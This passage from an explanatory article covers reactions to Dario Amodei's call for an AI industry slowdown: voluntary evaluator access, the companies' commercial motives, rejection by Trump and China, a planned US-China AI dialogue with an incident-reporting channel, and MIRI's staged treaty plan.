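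None of these steps would halt construction. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Amodei isn't asking for a moratorium and that the companies are still investing heavily. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him and promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also backed him, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. A company that withheld a model would still have used data centres to train it.

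These promises are voluntary, like most of the industry's safety measures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the International AI Safety Report that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. The leading companies also had commercial reasons to like the proposal. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that it and OpenAI were already well ahead of everyone else. A slowdown that bound all developers could help them keep that lead.

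Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's development. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips for China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown. Those controls would make a slowdown safer for Americans but much less attractive to China, which would have to agree to it.

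The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and planned to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) They would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent later said the dialogue would also cover methods for testing advanced models, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports.

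Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks. The governments have announced nothing that would limit data centres, chips or training.

MIRI's staged treaty plan also begins with openness and confidence-building, so the incident channel could be a first step. The next steps would require both leaders to believe that AI is dangerous even to the country that builds it first. Trump calls AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and in Shenzhen he said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it.
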